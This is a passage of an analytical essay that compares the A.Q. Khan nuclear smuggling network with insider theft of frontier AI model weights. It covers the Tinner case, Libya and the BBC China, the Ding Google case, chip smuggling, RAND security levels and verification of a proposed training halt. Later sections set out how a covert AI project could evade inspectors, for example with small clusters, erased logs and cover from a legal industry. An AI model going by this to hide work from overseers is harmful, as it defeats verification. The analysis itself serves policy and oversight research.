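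The council expected the prosecution to collapse, but an investigating magistrate took up the case in March 2008 at the request of federal prosecutors. When he asked the federal police to help him find copies of the destroyed papers, their director forbade them to help, and the council supported the director.

Copies turned up anyway, and in June 2009 the council decided to destroy only the most dangerous, which contained weapon plans. In a press release also titled *Fall Tinner* (2009), the Swiss justice ministry, EJPD, said the facts GPDel had collected showed the government had acted lawfully. But GPDel had found that the conditions for using emergency powers to protect national security were not met. After the magistrate intervened on 9 July, EJPD insisted in a second *Fall Tinner* release (2009) that the council alone still controlled the files. The case ended in 2012 with the sentences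 that let the Tinners go free.

### Natanz and the ship

Iran's program came to light separately from the spying on Khan's suppliers. At a press conference in Washington in August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz. The buildup to the war in Iraq overshadowed both this news and the revelation of North Korea's enrichment program later that year.

IAEA inspectors first visited Natanz in February 2003. Corera says Iran had described the site as a centre for studying desertification. When Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, asked his escort how Iran had made such progress, the man replied, "With information off the Internet." Another inspector, Trevor Edwards, had worked at URENCO in the early 1970s and recognised the machines at once.

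Iran at first said it had developed its centrifuges by itself and had not tested them with uranium. Inspectors then wiped surfaces at Natanz and at a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, to collect dust. The dust contained particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched. Either Iran had enriched the uranium or its equipment had come from a place where uranium had been enriched, and both possibilities contradicted Iran's account.

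In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye, after lying about the tests. It blamed the particles of highly enriched uranium on imported parts, an explanation that pointed to Pakistan. In 2005 the IAEA found that its evidence mostly supported this explanation.

Pressure on Pakistan was growing before anyone seized a ship. In September 2003 the IAEA's board asked all countries to help clarify Iran's purchases. Albright and Hinderstein explain that "all countries" was diplomatic code for Pakistan. That month Tenet met Musharraf in a New York hotel room and confronted him with details of Khan's activities.

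The ship's cargo had left Malaysia in August in five containers. According to OODA Loop, American satellites tracked it to Dubai, where someone relabelled it "used machinery" and moved it to the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. In October, Western governments had the ship diverted to Italy with help from the German and Italian authorities. Laufer says the ship carried components for 1,000 centrifuges, a tenth of the number Libya had ordered.

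The operation, though carefully planned, missed another container of P-2 parts aboard the BBC China. The container reached Libya in March 2004, and Gaddafi reported it to American intelligence and the IAEA. The Libyans warned that other parts of their orders had not arrived and might still turn up.

### Why Libya gave up its program

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official quoted by The Washington Times (2004), said that Gaddafi decided to admit to the programs once President Bush had made clear how dangerous his position was. The US commission instead called the seizure a "critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programs to outsiders.

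The process had begun before the seizure. Libya had been trying to improve relations with the West since the late 1990s, largely because it wanted foreign investment. According to the Washington Times, American and British officials had been meeting Libyans secretly in London for months, and Gaddafi met them in May 2003. A team from the CIA and MI6 had also visited Libya before the seizure. Corera dates that visit to September and a second one to December.

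The first visit and the seizure were only weeks apart, so a small mistake in either date could reverse their order. If the seizure came first, it would be more important, because it might have persuaded Gaddafi to let the team in. It would still have come several months after the talks began.

In the months before new evidence of Libyan purchases emerged in 1999 and 2000, American analysts who followed Libyan politics also thought that giving up the weapons would be a natural next step for Gaddafi. They could not be sure, because Libya was still buying parts. The commission adds that the program's lack of progress may have encouraged him to abandon it.

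The official British review judged that the war in Iraq had probably accelerated a process already under way. The seizure probably accelerated it too, but by affecting how much Libya disclosed more than whether it wanted a deal. Libya was still considering whether to admit everything when British and American officials confronted it with the evidence from the ship. Corera reports that even during the two visits the Libyans were reluctant to admit everything they had. They also feared that the United States would learn all it could and then invade. Once they knew how much the British and Americans had found out, hiding the rest was more dangerous.

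Libya's disclosure then gave governments equipment, documents and payment records that they could show to Pakistan and to one another. Intelligence reports could not easily provide such evidence. Corera calls Libya's decision a lucky break for the people trying to stop Khan. They had known about his business for years but had not agreed on how to end it.

### Khan's confession and pardon

Musharraf was reluctant to arrest Khan, whom most Pakistanis considered a hero. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, recalled telling Musharraf by phone in early 2004 that Washington would make its information public within a few weeks. "The next thing we knew," Powell said, Khan was in custody. But Pakistan had detained managers at Khan's laboratory the previous December, so the call seems to have sped up an investigation already under way.

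Khan's televised confession on 4 February 2004 was part of a bargain that, according to Corera, friends of his had negotiated with Musharraf. Khan accepted the blame and house arrest in return for a pardon and a promise that Pakistan would not hand him over to anyone. Corera thinks he could get these terms because he knew so much about other people and had smuggled some of his information abroad. Khan's letter to his wife fits this account.

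The bargain protected Pakistan's government and army as well as Khan, because it avoided a trial at which he might have spoken against them. Washington accepted it. At a hearing of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart* (2007), the Democrat Gary Ackerman complained that the Bush administration had repeatedly refused to press for direct access to Khan and had given Pakistan a squadron of F-16 fighters. The Republican Mike Pence replied that the United States had to be careful with a crucial ally in the war on terror.

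In both 1979 and 2004, the United States needed Pakistan's help because of a war in Afghanistan. The 2004 compromise was better than the earlier one because it closed Khan's business, but it left open whether he had other customers. Before the network collapsed, intelligence agencies had overheard his associates discussing a new customer, and by 2006 they had still not identified that customer for certain. A Pakistani court ended Khan's house arrest in 2009, and he died in October 2021.

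### Watching or stopping

For more than three years the CIA and MI6 watched the network supply Libya. British officials say they put off closing it down to learn how far it extended and what other customers were getting. Comparing the British dates with those in the IAEA's 2008 report on Libya shows what arrived in the meantime.

| Period | What intelligence had found | What Libya received |
|---|---|---|
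| 2000 | Khan was supplying enrichment equipment, probably to Libya | Two sample P-2s and some uranium gas |
| 2001 to early 2002 | Khan ran the business from Dubai and had parts made in Malaysia | More uranium gas, a machine workshop and bomb drawings |
| July 2002 to January 2003 | The network was central to Libya's program, and Libya's progress was becoming worrying | P-2 parts in large quantities |
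| October 2003 | The route and cargo of the BBC China | One container that the seizure missed |

Waiting let agencies identify more of the network's members, banks and shipping companies. In 2000 they had an incomplete picture and little evidence they could make public, and Khan still ran his laboratory. If they had seized one shipment then, his partners could have changed their routes and carried on. Acting early could also easily go wrong. Pakistan's search of a plane that year failed, probably after someone had warned Khan.

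Stopping Khan was also difficult. Corera says officials considered but rejected covert action against the plants in Malaysia, including blowing some up. Shutting down the network would have meant stopping businessmen in many countries and convincing governments that the intelligence was reliable. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States also needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, so it had more to lose by confronting Musharraf.

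But some of the deliveries the agencies learned about by waiting took place while they waited. The bomb drawings, for example, arrived when the agencies had been following the network for well over a year. Nobody outside the agencies knows whether they could have prevented that delivery, but learning about it should not count simply as a benefit of watching.

Waiting also seems to have revealed less about Iran than about Libya. An opposition group exposed Natanz, and the progress there stunned Heinonen, though the agencies may have known more than they told the IAEA. Iran's last known contact with the network was in 1999, so watching Khan's later deals would not necessarily have shown what Iranian engineers were doing with what Iran got from earlier ones.

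American analysts believed until 2003 that Libya might have a weapon by 2007, so officials were taking what then appeared to be a considerable risk. The gamble looks safer in hindsight because Libya could use little of what it received, but a customer with Iran's engineers could have made better use of the same deliveries.

The delay is reasonable until mid-2002 and harder to defend after that. In July 2002 the British knew that the network was central to Libya's program, but the BBC China was not diverted until 15 months later. Iraq distracted the British and American governments during that time. Collins and Frantz, in *Fallout*, go further and accuse the CIA of turning "a dismissive eye" to Khan for more than 25 years. That criticism is fair for the 1980s but not for the years after 2000, when the CIA was paying close attention and had decided to wait.

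### Light sentences and a new rule

Corera said in 2006 that people convicted of dealing with Khan had typically received sentences of one to two years, while a contract could be worth millions of dollars. Gotthard Lerch's first trial collapsed that year, but another German court convicted him in 2008.

Secrecy was one reason the network was hard to punish. Prosecutors had to prove that a supplier knew what a part was for, often without the intelligence that would have shown it. The Swiss government destroyed evidence it already had. The methods that exposed the network therefore also hindered prosecution, which is another drawback of relying on informants.

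The main legal response was United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004. It requires every state to ban private groups and individuals from acquiring or trading in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States must also control the export, transport, financing and brokering of related goods. This made controls compulsory even in countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, such as Malaysia.

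It left each government to write and enforce its own laws, which are of little use if customs officers cannot recognise a centrifuge part. Such laws also offer less protection when the government itself is involved in the trade, as Pakistan's may have been with North Korea. Albright, Brannan and Stricker complain in *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan* that the main successes against nuclear smuggling have too often depended on the last line of defence, such as seizures, military attacks and special intelligence operations. They want governments to rely more on trade controls, inspections and alert companies. The BBC China case supports their argument, since the ship's cargo had passed through Malaysia and Dubai before anyone stopped it.

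### Copies that nobody could recall

In its 2008 report on Libya, the IAEA warned that much of the network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread. The electronic files included centrifuge designs and, more worryingly, information on nuclear weapon design. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that people could send such files by email or carry them on memory sticks. In 2008 Arab News reported a diplomat's claim that the IAEA had known as early as 2005 that the network was offering a sophisticated weapon design electronically.

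According to Corera, the network began burning designs onto compact discs in Dubai in 2002. By then American and British intelligence had been following it for about two years. If he has the date right, stopping the network earlier might have kept some designs on paper, where every copy would have been easier to find. The discs are probably the most lasting consequence of the delay, because Libya's centrifuges could be shipped to the United States, but nobody could be sure of collecting every copy of a file.

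The danger depends on what the file contains and who has it. Iran and Libya both struggled even with centrifuge drawings and machines to copy, so a stray disc would not give a country an enrichment plant. A weapon design could be more useful to a state that already had bomb material and capable engineers. Investigators who find one copy cannot show that there are no others. The Swiss government could not rule out other copies even of papers in its own custody. It destroyed files in 2008, then had to decide in 2009 what to do with copies of them.

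## What an AI insider could carry away compared with centrifuge designs

A disc holding an AI model's weights would be much closer to a finished machine than a disc of Khan's centrifuge drawings, because anyone with the drawings still had to make or buy all the parts. This difference is the main difficulty for premise (F), that frontier AI resembles centrifuges. An insider at an AI company might take the weights, the code and methods for training them, his own expertise, or contacts with chip suppliers, and each of these has a rough counterpart in what Khan brought home.

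### Weights as a finished product

To train a model, a company runs thousands of chips for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers in the model's file until it performs well. A thief with a copy of the file can run the model without repeating the training, and so benefits from the compute the company has already used. With Khan's drawings, by contrast, Pakistan still had to do all the work of making the centrifuges.

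Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it said it had trained the largest version on more than 16,000 chips and that a compressed copy could run on a single server, which usually holds eight chips. Meta released the weights publicly, but the gap is probably also very large for models that companies keep secret.

The nearest counterpart in Khan's case to a stolen AI model file is the set of 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges that Libya received in 1997, rather than the blueprints. Even with complete machines, Libya needed about three years to get one working. The highly enriched uranium that China may have given Pakistan was closer to ready for use, but Pakistan could have used it only once, whereas someone who has a model file can copy it as often as they like.

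For premise (B), then, the recipient needs much less absorption capacity than it would for centrifuge designs, but it still needs chips, electricity and engineers who can run a large model. Such engineers are fairly common, because many companies and universities already run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If the stolen model was built for a company's own type of chip, the engineers would also have to adapt the software. That could take a while, but it is ordinary programming and much easier than learning to make a centrifuge rotor.

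The harder limit is scale. One server can do only so much work at a time, so a government that wanted thousands of copies of a model working at once would need a data centre, the closest equivalent in AI to an enrichment plant.

Model weights would also be easier to pass on than centrifuge designs. Khan's network left Libya to make its own centrifuge rotors, whereas a seller of weights could deliver everything except the chips at once. Khan's customers kept coming back because they needed parts and advice, but a buyer of weights could resell the file or give it away, and might become the seller's competitor. This is speculation, since there is no known case of anyone selling a leading company's stolen weights to a government.

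### Code, methods and the Google case

Training code, settings and research notes are the counterpart of Khan's drawings. Code has an advantage over drawings because it can be run, but it was written for a particular company's data, chips and internal tools and may not work well without them. The settings also don't show why the engineers chose them. Pakistani engineers had the same problem with URENCO's dimensions and materials.

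An AI insider's most valuable notes may be those on what failed. Many ideas work in small experiments but do badly in large ones, as Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a paper on how governments could police a halt to such research. A leading laboratory has already paid to find out which ideas work at large scale, and a thief with its records could avoid much of that expense.

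How much a thief would save depends on which method is stolen. Scher cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, took fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. Outsiders could probably find many of those ideas on their own. Stolen notes would save more on ideas that only a very large experiment can test. Scher adds that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research, so the saving is hard to estimate.

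The best-documented theft from an AI company involved information about hardware and the software that runs it. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's account does not mention model weights.

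Around June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document he circulated that November, which claimed about Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Pakistan's experience suggests that this would have been harder than the document implied. Google's engineers, like URENCO's, had written for colleagues who already knew the technology.

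It is unclear whether Ding achieved anything with the files. His lawyer told the jury that he "never used them" and never transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The lawyer had an interest in saying so, but prosecutors relied mostly on what Ding had promised investors and officials. Zhisuan developed software to help train AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but there is no public evidence that it built the supercomputer he had described.

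The case has moved back and forth since his indictment.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | A grand jury indicts Ding on four counts of stealing trade secrets |
| February 2025 | A new indictment charges seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage |
| 29 January 2026 | A jury in San Francisco convicts him on all 14 counts |
| 20 August 2026 | The judge, Vince Chhabria, throws out the espionage convictions |
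| 1 September 2026 | Chhabria sentences him to 12 months minus one day in prison |
| 19 October 2026 | The State Department imposes sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies |

An espionage conviction required proof that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, and Judge Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had this knowledge or intent when he took the files. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing he was harsher, calling it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but he may have meant that Ding stole persistently with little plan for using what he took.

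NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low. He also ordered two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Both sides are appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is challenging his theft conviction. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor under the new sanctions, denies ever investing in Zhisuan.

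Khan and Ding both took documents from employers that trusted them, and both boasted about what they could build. But Khan soon had a government's support, while Ding was still looking for investors and had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. We can therefore learn little from his case about how much the same documents could help an established Chinese company with its own chips and engineers.

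### Expertise from people and from models

Khan's three and a half years at FDO helped him choose parts and judge suppliers. AI researchers carry similar experience from one employer to the next, usually legally. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, so laboratories are bound to hire from each other.

American courts have had to decide when hiring becomes theft of trade secrets. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former researcher Xuechen Li. It claimed he had stolen secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to OpenAI, and had admitted this in writing with a lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI then sued OpenAI as well. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without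 letting xAI amend it.

Lin found that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed any secrets. The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct and did not decide what Li had done. It suggests that a company can gain much of a rival's experience by hiring people and talking to them. Pakistan gained in a similar way from Alam's and Shah's studies in Britain.

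AI differs more sharply from centrifuges when the stolen model itself has expertise. Khan's drawings left out tacit knowledge, but a model in training picks up skills that nobody has fully written down, such as finding out why a program fails. These skills are stored in the weights, so a thief who copies the weights gets the skills too. He might then use the model to do some of the work he lacks engineers for.

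Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to make the ratings. Claude did this work under human supervision, at a company with plenty of chips and with staff who know which questions are worth asking. A thief with the same model but without that supervision, staff and computing power would not get a quarter of Anthropic's research from it.

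Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, make a similar argument about bombs. They think AI could soon replace some of the scarce specialists that a nuclear program needs, and could guide less experienced staff through work that depends on tacit knowledge. Montgomery expects AI to change the spread of nuclear weapons very little because states will struggle to absorb it. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is already in wide commercial use, so most states will have people who know how to use it.

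They concede that models' expertise is often narrow and less reliable than a human researcher's. Their argument is probably stronger for AI research than for nuclear weapons, because most AI research takes place on computers, where a model can write a program, run it and correct it. In Iran, a model might have suggested checking how the technicians assembled the centrifuges, but someone would still have had to learn to assemble them properly.

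### Chips and the people who sell them

Khan's list of suppliers may have been worth more than his drawings, but an AI insider's contacts with chip suppliers would probably be worth much less. Only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, and everyone in the industry knows who they are. Chinese buyers have difficulty getting the best chips because the United States restricts their export to China. An AI company's contacts mostly sell to approved customers, and knowing those contacts wouldn't get a buyer approved.

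The people who most resemble Henk Slebos and Buhary Tahir are resellers and smugglers who work outside AI laboratories. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people in Florida over exports of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. One company involved, Janford Realtor, had never done any property business, according to prosecutors. The following month the department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

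At roughly $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips, a third of the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 but enough to run several hundred copies of a model that fits on an eight-chip server. Smuggling on this scale could therefore give a thief plenty of chips to run a stolen model, but far fewer than he would need to train a rival model from scratch. He might also avoid smuggling by renting chips in another country.

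Khan both brought the designs and knew where to buy the parts. With AI, the designs and the knowledge of where to buy hardware would probably come from different people, and a government would have to bring them together. China would not find this hard, since it already has large AI companies and data centres, but a small state or a private group would find it harder. Ding's files might also have reduced a country's need for foreign chips and supercomputers by helping it design its own, though it would still need factories able to make them.

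### Whether a stolen model would save time

Premise (D) is that theft saves time. Kemp's comparison with countries that worked alone cast doubt on this for Pakistan's first centrifuge. For AI, the comparison is more direct, because the alternative to stealing a model is waiting for an open-weight one that anyone can download for free. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. So someone who stole a leading model on the day of its release would gain about four months over someone who waited for a free model of similar ability.

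The real saving is reduced by the time it takes to get the model running, and increased if the thief took the model before its release. If setup takes one month, stealing a released model would save three months, and stealing one three months before its release would save six. A disorganised recipient that needed half a year to set up a released model would have done better to wait for the free one. Insiders matter more than this average suggests, because they are the most likely to have access to unreleased models.

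The lag can also be longer for particular skills than a single figure indicates, and it could change. If companies stopped publishing strong open-weight models, a stolen closed model would keep its advantage for longer.

Four months is very short compared with the useful life of Khan's designs, which Iran still relied on in 2010. Stolen weights don't degrade, but they fall behind as rival models improve. How much this matters depends on the thief's aim. Pakistan needed enough uranium for a weapon and didn't need the world's best centrifuge to get it. A criminal group may likewise need only a model good enough for one kind of attack, but a country trying to match American laboratories needs a better model every few months.

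To improve the stolen model, the thief would need skilled people, a lot of compute and, if he had taken only the weights, the training code and data. A model that can do AI research would help, and might let him extend a lead of a few months. But the laboratory would have the same model and probably more chips, so it could improve faster. He could instead keep stealing, which requires an insider who stays in place. Khan managed something like this for a while by writing to Veerman, but he needed Veerman to cooperate.

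A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without an insider through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a more capable one. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that six AI firms based in China had distilled leading American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejects such claims.

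Distillation gives an imperfect copy, and the developer still has to train its own model. But if the agencies are right, distillation may partly explain why open-weight models are only four months behind. Premise (A), that one person can take what a program lacks, would then be true but less important, because a competitor could get much of the same benefit without an insider. If American companies prevented distillation, the lag might grow and an insider would become more valuable.

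### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

As of October 2026, no company or government is known to have confirmed that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. The weights of less important models have leaked. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online after Meta shared it only with approved researchers. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, said that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. These leaks show that people with legitimate access to weights sometimes pass them on, although neither involved a state or one of the most capable models of the time.

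The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice the theft, and one that does may prefer not to disclose it. The Dutch government took more than three years to work out what Khan had taken.

Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, said after resigning in September 2026 that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies had infiltrated both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He knows how the companies operate, so his view deserves some attention, particularly his complaint that they check new staff much less thoroughly than defence contractors do. But NDTV reports no evidence that the spies exist.

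An arrest the following month gave the worry some support. The US Department of Justice accuses Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Staff found it on 30 September, about two days after it was placed. Police arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and he faces up to five years in prison, according to ANI's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. A court has kept him in custody after prosecutors argued that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", as Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports. No court has decided whether he is guilty, and the charge is unlawful recording, not spying for a government.

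OpenAI said there was no sign that anyone had taken weights, source code or customer data, according to HuffPost Greece's *ΗΠΑ*. If the accusation is true, Alfozan wanted to hear what executives said to each other. Meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, technical progress and company priorities, which are much harder to learn from a file. Alfozan had no authority to attend them, whereas FDO had let Khan into Almelo even though he lacked clearance.

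### Security levels

AI companies now often describe their defences in terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The report identifies 38 ways an attacker might try to obtain weights and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
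|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

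On the security scale in RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights", Khan would have been an SL3 problem at FDO, since he seems to have acted on his own initiative. An insider working for a state could be an SL4 or SL5 problem, because he would have experts and money behind him. The report's advice includes keeping weights in few places, giving fewer people access to them and running programs to detect disloyal staff. FDO did nearly the opposite when it let Khan, a metallurgist, read about whole centrifuges. But a laboratory can't simply lock its weights away, because many of its researchers need to work with them.

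The team thought that protection against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended security in line with SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations were for the future and did not describe the security the company had in place.

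In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls for its newest model, including a rule that no employee could reach the weights without a second person's approval. Its written standard aimed to stop most criminals and ordinary insiders, but explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. One of the more security-conscious laboratories was therefore not promising in 2025 to stop a determined, well-placed employee from taking the weights. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, so the exclusion may not reflect its current aims.

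## What the case suggests about finding covert AI projects

Training a frontier model is legal today, and most companies that do it announce it. Premise (E), that others do not find out in time, would start to matter for AI if governments agreed to restrict development and somebody continued in secret. No such agreement exists, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that fears AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction. Because they want a halt, they have a motive to believe that inspectors could verify one, though they acknowledge the gaps.

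Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any new training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong model in 2025. The limit for further training of existing models would be lower, at 10²³. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. The coalition would also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, but people could keep using existing models.

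### Why a halt would make a stolen model more valuable

Today a stolen model loses its lead quickly, because free models of similar ability follow about four months later. A halt would stop free models from catching up and make it illegal to train anything better, so a copy of the best model from the day of signing might still be among the best ten years later. The thief's lead over people with free models would last, though it would be no bigger than it is today.

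An AI model might also outlast human skill, because the skills in its weights don't fade. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that weapon designers' unwritten skills would die out if nobody practised them, and a long halt in AI research could do the same to researchers' skills.

A thief would also avoid the most visible part of the work. Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach their limit for new training. The limit for existing models is a tenth as high, so a cluster would reach it in a tenth of the time.

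| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach the limit for a new model | Time to reach the limit for an existing model | How easy the cluster is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | About 3 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1.2 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 12 days | Hard |
| 16 | 2 years | 73 days | Very hard, and legal to keep undeclared |

Suppose the best model when the agreement was signed had taken 100 times the computation now allowed for new training. A secret project would need almost four months to repeat that training on 10,000 chips, or more than three years on 1,000. With a stolen copy, it could start adapting the model on 100 chips and pass the lower limit in under two weeks. That would break the agreement but might not produce anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues set their limits cautiously because nobody knows how much training a dangerous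 model takes.

Copies of model weights taken before the agreement are the hardest case. Scher writes that automating the banned research would require unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model. He doubts companies' security would keep the weights from a well-resourced state. Inspectors could count chips after the signing but could not establish who already had a copy of the weights. Investigators had the same problem with the discs Khan's network made.

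### Why a halt would make the project easier to recognise

A government with centrifuges can say it wants reactor fuel, and Khan's suppliers could say they had sold ordinary goods. An AI halt would remove most such excuses. A cluster of 1,000 chips in an undeclared building would break the agreement whatever its owner said it was for. Governments also wouldn't have to prove the purpose of an unauthorised training run above the limits, because under the draft agreement they should assume the worst.

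A ban would also leave covert projects less legitimate activity to hide among. Scher guesses that frontier research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level as investors and law-abiding researchers left the field, though he calls the figure speculative. If it is roughly right, anyone still hiring frontier researchers and buying chips would stand out.

But a large legal AI industry could give a secret project cover. Western agencies missed Khan's first exports in the same way, because they thought his suspicious orders were for Pakistan's own program. Data centres could still run existing models, and the draft encourages research on narrow uses such as drug discovery, so a few hundred chips or a dozen programmers might have an innocent explanation. A small country with no AI industry would find them harder to explain. A halt would therefore help inspectors most against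 small states and private groups, and least against the United States and China, which have the most chips and researchers to divert.

### Comparing the signs

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) began the detailed comparison between nuclear and AI inspections. Others had already used nuclear arms control as a model for governing AI, but Baker found no earlier work that looked closely at verification. Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, verifying rules on large-scale training would be no harder than tasks governments had managed in nuclear treaties.

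This conclusion is more reassuring about declared sites than about hidden ones. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, but an earlier IAEA system, which concentrated on declared plants, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to a bomb using secret plants, the agency gained wider inspection rights in countries that agreed to them. By Baker's account, the IAEA still learns of suspect sites mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and has no comprehensive method of its own for finding them.

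Baker also separates finding a suspect site from confirming what happens there. An intelligence tip may be enough to find a site, but other governments may distrust a rival's spies, so inspectors need evidence they can show to everyone. An opposition group revealed the Natanz site, and uranium in the dust there helped disprove Iran's story.

| Sign | Khan's customers | A secret AI project |
|---|---|---|
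| Distinctive equipment | Tubes that matched URENCO casings; machines that an inspector recognised at once | Chips are easy to recognise, but legal data centres use the same ones |
| Shipments | Thousands of parts over many years, including those on the BBC China | Possibly one delivery, or none if the chips are already in the country |
| Buildings and power | Little to see from outside | Easy to see at 10,000 chips, hard below 1,000 |
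| Physical traces | Uranium particles | None |
| People | Informants, and suppliers whose phones agencies could tap | Informants, and researchers who drop out of sight |

A large AI project uses so much electricity that it is easier to find than a centrifuge plant, which uses little. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts before cooling. Facilities much larger than that need transmission lines that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre.

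This advantage disappears for small clusters, and projects may need smaller clusters over time. In recent years, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two thirds a year. If a secret project kept up that pace, a task that took 10,000 chips at the start would take about 370 three years later. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to ban research as well as large training runs.

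Investigators would also learn less from shipments. Libya's centrifuge order required many purchases, any of which someone might have noticed. A cluster of 100 chips is about 13 servers, which a project could buy once and use for years. Software research needs hardly any other purchases.

Uranium particles have no counterpart in AI. Copying a file of weights leaves no residue, and a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as before it. Computers keep logs, but the project controls them and can erase them. The draft partly makes up for this by making it a violation to have an undeclared cluster, so inspectors who find one don't need to show what it did. They would still need evidence of use at a declared data centre, or where someone has fewer than 16 chips.

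Scher proposes another substitute for physical traces. A project that has developed a new training method on a small hidden cluster may want to use it on a much larger one, and most of the larger clusters would be declared. Inspectors could review the code for every large run for unpublished methods. They might also test models for improvements that the models' known training could not explain. Both checks would miss a project that never used a declared cluster and never showed anyone its model.

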